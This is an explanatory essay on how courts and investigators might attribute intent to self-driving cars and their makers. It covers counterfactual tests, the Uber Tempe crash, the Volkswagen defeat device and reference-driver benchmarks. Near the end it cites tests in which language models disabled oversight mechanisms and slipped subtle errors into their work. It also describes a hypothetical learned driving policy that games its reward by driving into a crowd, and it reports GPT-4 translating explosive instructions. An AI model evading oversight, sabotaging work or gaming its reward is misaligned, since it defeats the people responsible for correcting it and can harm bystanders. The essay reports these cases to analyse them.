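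They also found that the verdict can depend on which alternatives are compared. Suppose a man can either save two people and ruin his new shoes, or save one other person and keep the shoes clean, and he saves the one. If his choice is compared only with doing nothing, he intended to save that person. If it is also compared with saving the two, he intended to protect his shoes as well. A car's intent can likewise look different depending on whether investigators compare its action with coasting, braking, or what a considerate driver would have done.

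Ashton drew on the law to list twelve requirements for any definition of intent that a court could apply to an algorithm. The agent must have had a choice, must have acted, and must have foreseen, given its own view of the world, that the action could cause the result. The intent must exist when the agent acts, whether or not the plan succeeds. An agent that intends an end also intends the steps needed to reach it. Ward and colleagues say that their definition meets most of the requirements, including the one about necessary steps. By their definition, a robot sent for coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if someone else were certain to bring them.

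Ashton's own definition of direct intent is broader. The agent must have had alternatives, been able to observe the result, and foreseen that it could cause that result. It must also have aimed at the result, but it meets this condition if some other action was less likely to cause the result. Ashton defends this as a description of what courts do. If someone knowingly points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires, nobody asks for further proof of their aim.

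The clause is too broad for cars. An indifferent car that detected a pedestrian, could have braked and drove on would count as directly intending to hit her. So would a car that knowingly took a small extra risk to save time. Taken literally, the clause also classifies the aircraft bombing, the textbook case of oblique intent, as direct intent. Ashton acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a car that always chose the safest action might never leave the garage.

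Another of Ashton's definitions covers intent before any harm has happened. An agent has this intent if it is committed to acting in a certain way if some situation arises, and would intend the result in that situation. A car with a fixed policy is committed in this way. An investigator could use soid to check whether there is any situation in which the car would wait to lure another driver, and so find the plan before the first crash. Ashton draws the awkward conclusion that, under the English law on attempts, putting such a program into use might already be a crime.

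### Reading intent from behaviour

A learned policy may not have the goals its developers rewarded, so investigators can't safely infer its utility from its reward function. Ward and colleagues therefore add a version of their definition of intent that doesn't mention utility. Investigators fix an outcome so that it will happen whatever the system does, and see whether the system changes its behaviour. If it does, they conclude that it intended the outcome.

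The two versions give the same answer under two conditions. The system must be robustly optimal, meaning it chooses the best available policy after any change to its environment, and it must depart from its default policy only when that makes it strictly better off. To prove this, suppose the system switches from π to π′ when the outcome is fixed, but did not intend the outcome. Then π must still have been strictly better than π′ with the outcome fixed, so a robustly optimal system would not have switched. The strict-gain condition deals with ties. If fixing the outcome makes π and π′ equally good, an optimal system could stay with π, and investigators would miss the intent.

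Ward and colleagues illustrate the behavioural version with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. Other researchers had trained a program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they placed a coin in front of the character, the program ignored it and kept running to the right, although it had seemed to have learned to get the coin. A second program, trained on levels with the coin in various places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was nearby. By the behavioural test, the second program intended to get the coin and the first did not, even though both would have collected it on the original levels.

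They also report a case where the test misleads. They asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to translate into English a French text with instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they repeated the request and added that the user already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Because its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, a simple application of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

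Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, like the nephew who didn't know whom he had run over. Or it may have known all along, and the explicit mention led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. In that case, they concede, the teaching may have been intentional. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. Changing a street scene can have similar side effects, for example if a new object alters what the car's software detects.

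Driving policies are also far from robustly optimal. A policy trained in ordinary traffic has never encountered a pedestrian who will be hit whatever the car does. If investigators create that situation in a simulator and the car's behavior doesn't change, the policy may have no trained response to it. Unchanged behavior is therefore weak evidence that a learned policy did not intend a collision.

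### Three policies at the crosswalk

This example applies the definition to the crosswalk, using invented figures. Suppose the car can either drive on and certainly hit the pedestrian, or brake and avoid her but arrive late. Every policy gets 10 points for arriving on time. For a collision, the aiming policy gets 500 points, the indifferent policy gets none, and the careful policy loses 1,000.

| Option | Aiming policy | Indifferent policy |
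|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 510 | 10 |
| Brake | 0 | 0 |
| Brake, with the collision guaranteed | 500 | 0 |
| Brake, with on-time arrival guaranteed | 10 | 10 |
| Brake, with both guaranteed | 510 | 10 |

For the indifferent policy, braking becomes as good as driving on once the car is sure to arrive on time, so arriving on time is its only reason for driving on and the collision is a side effect. For the aiming policy, braking becomes as good only when the car is sure both to arrive on time and to hit the pedestrian, so the policy intends both outcomes.

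With these figures, the behavioural test can also fail to tell the two cars apart. If investigators guarantee only the collision, the aiming car still gains 10 points by driving on, so it drives on, just as the indifferent car does. To find the difference, investigators would have to guarantee the collision and the arrival time together, but with a real car they would not know in advance which combinations of outcomes to try. Ward and colleagues accept that checking every combination is infeasible in practice.

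A careful policy that has detected the pedestrian brakes, because driving on would score −990. If she were certain to be unharmed, driving on would score 10, more than braking, so the policy brakes to avoid hitting her. If the road is so slippery that the car hits her anyway, the collision is not intentional.

If the perception software has lost track of the pedestrian, the careful policy keeps driving in order to arrive on time, and the collision is again unintentional. An investigator would use soid again to distinguish the careful policy from the indifferent one.

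Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a different rule for blame than for intent. In one of their examples, a man drives after several beers and runs over a pedestrian. He may have honestly thought an accident was unlikely, but they would judge his blame by how likely he should have thought it was. By that standard, a car that lost sight of a pedestrian could have had no intent to harm them, while its makers are still to blame for what it failed to see.

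### Swerving into one person to spare several

Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches five people on a crosswalk. It can go straight and kill all five, or swerve onto the sidewalk and kill one man. Its policy counts each death as −1, so it swerves.

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the car intended to save the five people, not to kill the man on the pavement. If his death were guaranteed whatever the car did, going straight on would score −6 and swerving −1, so the car would still swerve. If the five were guaranteed to survive, going straight on would score 0 and swerving −1, so the car would go straight on. The car would also have swerved to save the five if the pavement had been empty.

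This is a version of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner likewise conclude that the bystander doesn't intend the one death, but they hold him fully blameworthy for it. In their account, the degree of blame for an outcome is how much more likely the action made it than an alternative would have, reduced if the alternative was burdensome. The intention quotient is based on a similar comparison, and for the man on the pavement it would be 1, the same score as for a car that was trying to hit him.

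Criminal law also has a category for such a death, called oblique intent. In *R v Woollin*, a 1990s murder case, England's highest court settled that judges should tell jurors they may find intent if death or serious injury was "a virtual certainty" as a result of what the defendant did, and the defendant realised it. The death of the man on the pavement fits that description because it was practically certain and the policy's calculation included it, though it was not the purpose of the swerve.

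Definitions based only on an agent's reasons leave this out. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, fills the gap with a threshold C, a probability close to 1. An agent that directly intends one result also obliquely intends a side effect if either of these is true:

- P(side effect, given the action) > C
- P(side effect, given the action and the intended result) > C

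The second condition covers plans that will probably fail. Suppose that the bomb on the plane has only a 1.5% chance of going off. The passengers will probably live, so the first condition is not met. But they are certain to be dead if the bomb explodes and the insurer pays, so the bomber obliquely intends to kill them. Investigators don't need to know the agent's utility to show oblique intent, as they would for direct intent. Under the first condition, they don't even need to identify what the agent was trying to achieve, only what it predicted.

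With C at 0.95, the swerving car obliquely intends the man's death if it estimated a 99% chance of killing him, but not if it estimated a 60% chance. Neither kind of intent settles whether saving five people justifies the swerve.

The result changes if the car can avoid the five only by hitting the man and being stopped by the impact. He is then a means, and direct intent covers means. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner analyse the equivalent trolley case, in which the side track loops back to the main one and only the man's body stops the trolley. They find that the answer depends on how the modeller defines the variables. The bystander intends the hit but not the death if "the trolley hits the man" and "the man dies" are separate variables, but intends the death if a single variable stands for both.

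The choice of variables could therefore decide whether an expert concludes that a car intended to kill. This matters somewhat less in law because serious injury is enough under the *Woollin* direction, so a driver who meant to hit someone at speed gains little by saying he never meant to kill.

The distinction between means and side effects also matters in ethics. Under the doctrine of double effect, an act with a bad effect can be permissible if the agent intends only the good effect, doesn't use the bad one as a means, and does more good than harm. People's judgements partly follow this doctrine. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite research in which participants found it less acceptable to pull the lever when the track looped back. In other experiments, approval of pulling it rose with the number of people it would save.

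Few real decisions involve certain deaths. A planner (the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path) could more plausibly shift small risks from some people to others. Suppose it adds up the expected harm to everyone nearby and moves the car half a metre away from a group of pedestrians. This cuts the chance of hitting one of them from 1% to 0.2%, but raises the chance of hitting a cyclist on the other side from 0.1% to 0.3%. If the car then hits the cyclist, it didn't directly intend to, because it would have made the same move if the cyclist hadn't been there. It didn't obliquely intend to either, because a 0.3% chance is far from practical certainty.

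The remaining possibility is recklessness, which depends on whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. Ashton argues that no single percentage can settle this, because a 0.5% chance of breaking a window is not comparable to a 0.5% chance of killing someone. Small risks also add up when software repeats them. If a fleet of cars makes the same move past 1,000 cyclists, the chance that at least one cyclist is hit is about 95%. The company that chose the planner could therefore have been nearly certain that somebody would be hit, even though no single pass was close to practically certain to hit anyone.

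## Looking for intent in the people who built the car

A company can be nearly certain that its fleet will hit somebody even when no single car's software predicts a collision. Some critics would look for intent only in the people who are nearly certain of this, because software has no guilty mind.

### The case against asking about the car

A landmine that explodes when somebody steps on it makes an injury as likely as any setting of its trigger could, so its intention quotient would be 1. Yet people look for intent only in those who made or buried the landmine, not in the landmine itself. Critics can argue that we should likewise look for intent in the people who built a car, not in the car.

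The driving can also fail to show the most important fact, which is what the engineer intended. Suppose one engineer wants to subtract 500 points whenever a simulated car hits a pedestrian, but leaves out the minus sign. Another adds 500 points because he wants to kill people. Their reward functions are identical, so training can produce the same policy from both, and then no test of the driving could tell the cars apart. The evidence that one engineer made a terrible mistake and the other intended murder is in their messages, code reviews and reactions to the first test results.

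There is also a practical reason to look for intent in the people who built the car. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that the law treats an AI system as property, so nobody can sue it. They cite opponents of legal personhood for AI, who warn that developers would use an artificial "person" to deflect blame, that nobody could jail it, and that nobody could collect damages from it if it owned nothing. If an expert testified that the car intended the collision, a jury might also lose interest in the people who built the car.

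These arguments are strong on who should answer for a crash, but the car's behaviour still matters. Without a test of the driving, people may not think to look for a missing minus sign. The policy also has to come off the road, whichever engineer built it.

### Legal routes from the car to its makers

The most direct way to find intent in the people who built the car is to treat the car as their instrument. Under the innocent-agent doctrine, someone who deliberately causes a blameless intermediary to commit a crime is as guilty as if he had committed it himself, as when a poisoner sends the poison by an unsuspecting courier. Mukherjee and Chang argue that an AI system fits the courier's role perfectly because it can act but can't be guilty. The doctrine applies only when the person using the intermediary is guilty, so it would cover an engineer who wanted the car to kill but not one who made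 a mistake.

Civil law can hold a careless engineer liable even if nobody wanted the harm, because the test is whether a reasonable designer would have foreseen and prevented it. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, a person must take a precaution if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L. Suppose a better braking system costs $300 per car and removes a 1 in 20,000 chance of a death valued at $10 million. P × L is then $500, so leaving the system out is negligent. Modern product-liability law uses a similar test of whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

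A company has no mind either, so courts look to the people who work for it. In 1909 the US Supreme Court allowed a corporation to be held criminally liable for what its employees did in the course of their work. Courts may also attribute the intent of senior officials to the company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court went further and let a jury combine what different employees knew.

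Combining what different employees know can establish a company's knowledge, but not its purpose. If one engineer knows that the software loses track of pedestrians and another knows that the car brakes late, the company can be said to know both facts. But combining such facts doesn't show that anyone wanted to hit a pedestrian. Prosecutors must still prove that at least one person had that purpose.

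### Operational agency

Mukherjee and Chang propose a way to use the software as evidence about its makers. They call it "operational agency", a legal fiction under which a court examines an AI system as if it were an agent in order to find human fault. The system itself never becomes a defendant. The court would examine three features:

- **What the system pursues**, such as its reward function, as evidence of its makers' purpose.
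- **What it can predict**, including logged warnings and risk scores, as evidence of what they should have foreseen.
- **How it is safeguarded**, as evidence of the care they took.

They compare a system's objective to a corporate policy, because both record what an organisation wanted done. A reward function written to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of intent to infringe. If an instruction to maximise users' engagement regardless of the consequences foreseeably led to harmful content, it would be evidence of recklessness or negligence instead.

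The missing minus sign shows the limit of this inference. Both engineers' reward functions award 500 points for a collision, so someone who looked only at the reward functions would conclude that both engineers intended collisions. A reward function is good evidence of intent only when other records show that the engineer meant to write it that way.

In their own driving case, Mukherjee and Chang look at safeguards and foreseeability instead of the objective. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw the victim into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging the trapped pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Mukherjee and Chang fault the safeguards because two other developers, Waymo and Mobileye, had published designs that bring a car to a safe stop in such an event. They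 also argue that the harm was foreseeable because the car's sensors had detected the first impact.

Part of that argument relies on hindsight. They cite Cruise's investigation and safety recall as proof of what the company should have known, but both came after the crash. Those documents support negligence because they show that the software had a defect somebody could have found, but they don't show that anyone at Cruise had found it before the crash. Cruise later paid a $500,000 criminal penalty for submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, not for the way the car drove.

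### Measuring intentionality as a design choice

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) argue in *Intentionality is a Design Decision* that developers choose how much a system behaves like an intentional actor when they decide how much it remembers, how far ahead it plans and what it may do unprompted. If developers can choose this, they can also limit it, provided someone can measure it.

Chiappetta and Mahari's proposed measure, the Functional Intentionality Test, scores a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions without being told), persistence over time, and coherence. The overall score is the plain average. An average below 1 puts the system at level 0, and 3.6 or more puts it at level 4, the highest. They estimate that a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts would score about 3.0, or level 3, and suggest that a lawyer should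 then have to approve its key clauses.

The score measures how strongly a system pursues goals, whatever they are. A careful car that plans well ahead could reach level 3 or 4, and so could an equally capable car that tries to hit pedestrians. A crude program that steers at the nearest person would score lower than either, because it doesn't plan. The score therefore can't distinguish a car that aims at pedestrians from one that takes care to avoid them. It could help show that a company had chosen to give a car more independence than the company was prepared to supervise, though Chiappetta and Mahari describe the score as a proposal that nobody has yet validated.

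### What a design record can show

The best evidence of purpose would be a requirement that the car cause collisions, or a reward for collisions with a message explaining why it was added. A reward without such a message may still have an innocent explanation. The Tartu researchers had a good reason to build simulated drivers that largely ignore collisions, and a security team might train a dangerous car to test defences against it.

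Test results and risk memos are better evidence of knowledge. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court relied on Ford's internal cost-benefit analyses, the "Pinto memos", as evidence that the company knew about its fuel system's risks. Such a memo can show that a company weighed deaths against money, but not that it wanted people to die. A company that never did the calculation may have been more careless than one that did.

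Overriding a warning can make the fault more serious. If no one noticed that a car failed to detect people in dark clothing, the makers may have been negligent. If a tester reported the problem and a manager released the car anyway, the manager may have been reckless, even though the car drives the same way in both cases. Good records can therefore count against a company that ignored the warnings in them, while a company that tested little has fewer warnings to override.

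### What a finite penalty proves

Any car that moves has some chance of hitting somebody, so any software that chooses between moving and waiting has to trade risk against progress. Lawyers who obtain a car's reward function may therefore find a line that subtracts, say, 1,000 points for hitting a pedestrian. That line doesn't by itself show that the company considered a pedestrian's death acceptable.

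Suppose a manoeuvre gains g points and adds a probability p of a collision that costs K points. A planner that maximises its expected score will choose the manoeuvre when

p × K < g, or p < g / K

If each second saved is worth 1 point and the collision penalty K is 1,000, the planner will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian to save one second, because it treats one collision as equal to about 17 minutes of delay. If K is a billion, the acceptable chance falls to one in a billion, and a collision equals almost 32 years of delay. Only the first penalty makes the planner a reckless driver, although both are finite.

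With an infinite penalty for collisions, every action with any collision risk would score minus infinity, so the planner could not rank gentle braking above full acceleration. If staying parked were the only action without risk, the car would never leave. Engineers can instead forbid any manoeuvre whose collision risk exceeds a fixed limit, but any limit above zero still allows some risk.

A finite penalty is therefore no evidence of aiming. Its size relative to the other rewards can be evidence of how much care the makers took, and Knox and colleagues used it to compare published reward functions with a drunk teenage driver. But an investigator also has to check whether the penalty rose later in training and whether a separate safety system can overrule the policy. A lower penalty for hitting pedestrians than for hitting parked cars would suggest contempt for pedestrians, but not a wish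 to hit them. The sign matters more than the size, because a positive score for collisions, like the one soid's developers gave their pathological car, needs an explanation that a small penalty does not.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo SUV, with its own driving software, and a human operator was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

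The software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, and kept switching between those two and bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. Three tenths of a second later that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do. Then it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph.

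Several of Uber's design choices contributed to the danger, and the company changed all of them afterwards.

| Before the crash | Uber's reason | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| The software did not expect people to cross away from crosswalks | Not stated | It treats jaywalking as a possibility |
| It dropped an object's history when the classification changed | Not stated | It keeps the history |
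| It suppressed hard braking for one second | False alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres | No suppression |
| It did not brake hard merely to soften a crash | It relied on the operator to step in | It brakes to soften a crash too |
| Volvo's own emergency braking was off | The two systems' radars and brake commands could conflict | Volvo's system stays on |
| One operator per car | A tablet had simplified the job, and Uber could test more cars | Two operators |

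These choices made a collision more likely, but none made the car aim for one. The suppression applied to every kind of hazard, and its stated purpose was to prevent needless swerving and braking. The plan to steer around Herzberg is direct evidence against an aiming policy. The software was also not indifferent to pedestrians in general, because it could predict a mid-block crossing as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It was closest to a careful policy with serious faults, although it drove much as an indifferent one would in the seconds when it had lost Herzberg's path.

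The case against Uber is that it knew about jaywalkers and failed to guard against hitting them. Its training prepared operators for jaywalkers, and operators said in interviews that they occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Volvo later simulated the crash with the car's standard emergency braking switched on, assuming ideal sensors and varying Herzberg's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and slowed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

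Uber's main safeguard was the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that people who supervise automation typically become inattentive, that Uber had done too little to prevent this, and that Uber's supervisors rarely checked the in-car video.

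This is strong evidence of negligence by the company. To show recklessness, somebody at Uber would have to have recognised that the combination of lost tracking, suppressed braking and a single operator was seriously dangerous, and gone ahead anyway. The NTSB found that the company lacked adequate means of assessing risk, which makes it less likely that anyone had recognised the combined danger.

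Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The local county attorney's office had worked with the company and passed the decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for Yavapai County. Polk (2019) wrote in a letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. She did not explain why, and she sent the case back for further review. By then, Uber had settled with Herzberg's family (Fortune, 2019).

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who had designed none of the features in the table, was the only person to face charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*. She later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years.

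### The Volkswagen emissions software

Investigators found deliberate design in Volkswagen's diesel cars. The cars contained a "defeat device", software that recognised an official emissions test and kept pollution low only during the test.

Felix Domke, a security researcher, found the mechanism by analyzing the code from his own car. In a talk transcribed on Amara, he describes a routine labelled "acoustic function" that used the car's speed, the time since the engine started and other signals to control emissions. He confirmed what it did by driving the car through the test cycle and logging the results. This was a counterfactual test much like those proposed for driving policies, because he compared how the same car behaved in and outside test conditions.

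Domke then worked with academic researchers to look for the same pattern elsewhere. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues searched about 900 versions of engine software and found a potential defeat device in more than 400, covering eight years. A routine that matches the official test so closely and survives for so long is unlikely to be a programming mistake. The routine also did nothing until a carmaker entered specific parameters to turn it on, according to UC San Diego's *Researchers Find Computer Code that Volkswagen Used to Cheat Emissions Tests*.

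Code like this shows that someone intended to treat the test differently, but not who or why. Evidence about the people involved helped answer both questions. According to a criminal complaint summarised by Automotive Fleet, the plan dates to 2006, when engineers realised that their new diesel engine could not meet stricter US limits and began designing software to recognise the test. A supplier, IAV, agreed to plead guilty and pay $35 million. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* states that IAV and its co-conspirator knew that the cars broke the limits and worked together to design, test and install the cheating software.

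Volkswagen itself pleaded guilty to conspiracy, to importing cars by means of false statements, and to obstruction of justice for destroying documents. No jury had to infer the company's intent, because Volkswagen admitted a detailed statement of facts in its plea agreement. It also accepted legal responsibility for what its employees had done. The Supreme Court has allowed companies to be held criminally responsible for their employees' acts since 1909.

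Even here, the intent was to deceive regulators, not to harm the people who breathed the exhaust. The extra pollution was a known side effect, and the engineers would have had no reason to cheat if they could have built a clean engine with the same performance at the same price. A carmaker that hid its software's failure to detect pedestrians could likewise commit deliberate fraud without aiming at pedestrians.

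Uber's software also contained a rule that held back a safety function, so the presence of such a rule is weak evidence of intent. Volkswagen's rule depended on whether the car was being tested, and the engineers explained why, whereas Uber's depended on how hard the car would have to brake, and the stated reason for it was a real engineering problem.

### When the makers and the policy don't match

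A learned policy can come to aim at pedestrians even though its makers wanted the opposite. Suppose a reward function subtracts 1 point for each second of driving, to discourage dawdling, and 20 points for a collision, which also ends the drive. A simulated car stops at a crosswalk where a crowd will take another 60 seconds to cross. A policy that learns to maximise this score will drive into the crowd, because that loses about 20 points while waiting loses at least 60.

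Under Ward and colleagues' definition, such a policy intends the collision as a means of ending the drive. Its makers did not intend the collision, and their reward function included a penalty for hitting people. A court that read only that line of the function would take it as evidence that they had been careful.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes tests in which language models disabled oversight mechanisms or slipped subtle errors into their work, although nobody had trained or rewarded them to deceive. These were not driving systems, but the tests show that an AI system can adopt a harmful strategy that nobody planned.

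The makers of the crosswalk car would probably be negligent, since testing it with a few simulated crowds would have exposed the fault. If the behaviour appeared only in circumstances that no reasonable test would have covered, Mukherjee and Chang would find nobody at fault, even if the car had aimed at the victim. They keep this exception narrow by holding developers responsible for any risk flagged in the system's own logs.

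The opposite mismatch occurs when an engineer wants the car to kill pedestrians but trains it badly. Suppose he rewards collisions, but trains the car so poorly that it nearly always brakes for pedestrians. At a typical crosswalk, the lowest possible collision probability is 0.02, the highest is 0.90, and his policy's is 0.10. The scope of agency is 0.88 and the intention quotient is 0.08 / 0.88, or about 0.09. Under the thresholds from the crosswalk experiment, this would count as evidence of non-intentional behaviour.

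That verdict describes the driving correctly, but it doesn't clear the engineer. Criminal law punishes attempts, so a court could convict him of attempted murder based on his reward function and messages, even if the car never touched anyone.

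## Judging the driving and leaving intent out

To convict that engineer, prosecutors would have to prove what he wanted, but anyone his car hit could claim compensation without proving it. Some legal scholars think courts should handle most harm by AI this way, by looking at how the system behaved and how carefully people built it.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) note that many legal rules make liability depend on what the defendant intended, and that today's AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do. A company might therefore escape liability by giving a person's job to a program. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

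They also conclude that the best reason for the law to require proof of a mental state is to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in cases about online threats to show that the speaker had some awareness of frightening people. Without that rule, fear of prosecution might silence people who had done nothing wrong. A program has no liberty to lose and can't be frightened into silence, so this reason doesn't apply to it.

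The argument works well for a damages claim against a robotaxi company. It is weaker if the penalty is prison, because the sentence would fall on an engineer or a manager, who does have liberty to lose.

Ayres and Balkin propose that courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or could hold the people who design, maintain and use it to a standard of reasonable care. The presumption is too broad for cars. Any company can foresee that a large fleet will eventually hit somebody, so even a careful car would be presumed to intend its rare collisions. The tort rule they cite in support is narrower, and covers only people who know that the harm is certain or substantially certain.

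Reasonable care is the more useful standard. Ayres and Balkin apply it to defamation and copyright, not to driving, but the reasoning carries over. They would compare a chatbot that invents a criminal record for someone to a badly designed product rather than a reckless journalist. Likewise, a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian would be a badly designed product rather than a reckless driver.

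### Programs that nobody can explain

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, had reached a similar view for a different reason, which is that even the makers of a learned program may be unable to explain its decisions. He calls a program a strong black box if nobody can work out how it reached its decisions, even afterwards, and a weak one if investigators can probe it and roughly rank the factors that influenced them.

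Bathaee gives the example of *United States v. Coscia*, in which a trader was convicted of "spoofing", or placing orders and then cancelling them to move prices. The programmer testified that the trader had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". If a learned program had started spoofing on its own while maximising profit, the programmer would have had no such request to describe. Intent requirements are most common where penalties are most severe, so Bathaee warns that the most harmful conduct could go unregulated when an AI system engages in it.

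He opposes holding developers liable for every harm regardless of fault, arguing that they can't take precautions against harms they can't predict and that small firms couldn't bear the risk. He prefers a sliding scale, on which people bear more responsibility the less they supervise and understand a system. He would accept something close to strict liability at the far end of that scale, for opaque systems that work alone and harm other people when they fail. He mentions medical procedures, but a robotaxi also fits this description.

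Opacity is a bigger problem for finding the makers' intent than for testing the policy. To calculate an intention quotient, investigators need to know what a network does in each state, but not why. Bathaee would reply that machines have no intent to find, and that an opaque program's conduct may reveal nothing about what its makers wanted.

But opacity may not protect the makers from a negligence claim. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that developers shouldn't escape liability by claiming that a novel or obscure path to a harm made it unforeseeable.

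### Suing a carmaker without proving intent

In a negligence claim, the injured pedestrian has to show that the company owed her reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that this caused her injury. The evidence is about the company's conduct, for example that it never simulated a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, or that it ignored a test in which the car braked too late.

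A design-defect claim is about the product. The plaintiff's lawyers would propose an alternative design, such as a rule that slows the car from 10 to 5 metres per second for the last 20 metres before a crosswalk hidden by a parked vehicle. The rule would add about two seconds to a trip for each hidden crosswalk, and the court would weigh that delay against the injuries the rule would prevent. The claim does not depend on whether the car approached too fast because its reward function rewarded collisions or ignored pedestrians, or because nobody had thought about parked trucks.

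If the design was sound but one car left the factory with a misaligned camera, an injured pedestrian could claim for a manufacturing defect. The company would then be liable even if it had taken every possible care.

An aiming policy, an indifferent policy and a careful policy with a serious fault can therefore all lead to compensation, but an unavoidable accident doesn't, because no reasonable alternative would have prevented it. Shrestha, in *Nature, Nurture, or Neither?*, identifies a harder case, in which the harm comes from an AI system's own judgement and not from anything a human designed. A learned policy may have no faulty line of code to show the court, but the pedestrian's lawyers can still compare what the car did with what a good driver would have done.

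### Reference drivers

Engineers compare a self-driving car with a human by putting a simulated human driver, called a reference driver, into the same conflict. If the reference driver avoids the collision and the car doesn't, the car has failed.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, calls its reference driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a sober driver who is always watching the danger, which no real driver manages. To set its response time, analysts mark when another road user starts to do something surprising and when the need to react has become clear. The shorter the interval between the two, the faster the model responds. In an example from Waymo (2022), it responds faster to a car ahead that suddenly brakes hard than to a danger that develops slowly.

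NIEON then brakes, reaching its maximum deceleration of 8.3 m/s² in a little under 0.3 seconds. The software also simulates braking while swerving left and while swerving right, and counts the best result of the three manoeuvres, whereas a human would have to choose one without knowing the result.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) tested Waymo's software against this model. They simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with a Waymo car in place of one of the original drivers. In 16 cases the car had to act urgently because of what someone else did. It prevented 12 of these collisions, and NIEON prevented 10. The Waymo car reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON.

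An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing what the reconstructions were for. But Waymo built the car's software, the reference driver and the simulator, and a difference of two collisions in 16 is small.

Waymo also uses NIEON to help decide whether its cars are ready for a new area. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. In some, a pedestrian jumps from the back of a delivery truck. The scenarios fall into 35 groups, and the car passed by doing at least as well as NIEON in each group on both collisions and serious injuries. For pedestrians and cyclists, Waymo used a faster-reacting NIEON.

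UN Regulation 157, which sets approval requirements for automated lane keeping, uses reference drivers for a narrower purpose. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) describes the regulation's scope as motorway driving below 60 km/h without lane changes. The main danger there is another car cutting in, so the regulation's driver models are not designed for crosswalks.

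*Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares several such models. One is the "careful and competent human driver" model from an appendix to the regulation. Another is a simple rule based on the regulation's main text. It calculates how long the two cars would take to collide if neither changed course or speed. If that time is too short, the model brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.35-second delay.

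A third model, the fuzzy safety model, imitates a driver who anticipates trouble. It rates the danger from 0 to 1 and brakes gently when the danger is low and harder as it grows. Its developers built it to distinguish preventable cut-ins from unpreventable ones, according to *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025). The settings in the table come from *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which follows the regulation.

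| | NIEON | Fuzzy safety model | Simple time-to-collision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Depends on the situation | 0.75 s | 0.35 s |
| Hardest braking | 8.3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| How fast braking builds up | 30 m/s³ | 12.65 m/s³ | Not specified |
| Can swerve | Yes | No | No |

A car could fail when compared with one of these drivers and pass when compared with another. The result depends on the choice of reference driver, just as the intention quotient depends on the comparison set.

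Testers can also grade how cautious a car is. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 108 cut-in tests of Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware had no collisions, and 98 of the runs fell in the most cautious class on one measure. Two runs were rated "aggressive", but in both the vehicles already overlapped lengthwise when the test began, so the rating may reflect the starting positions more than the driving.

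### Stopping at the crosswalk

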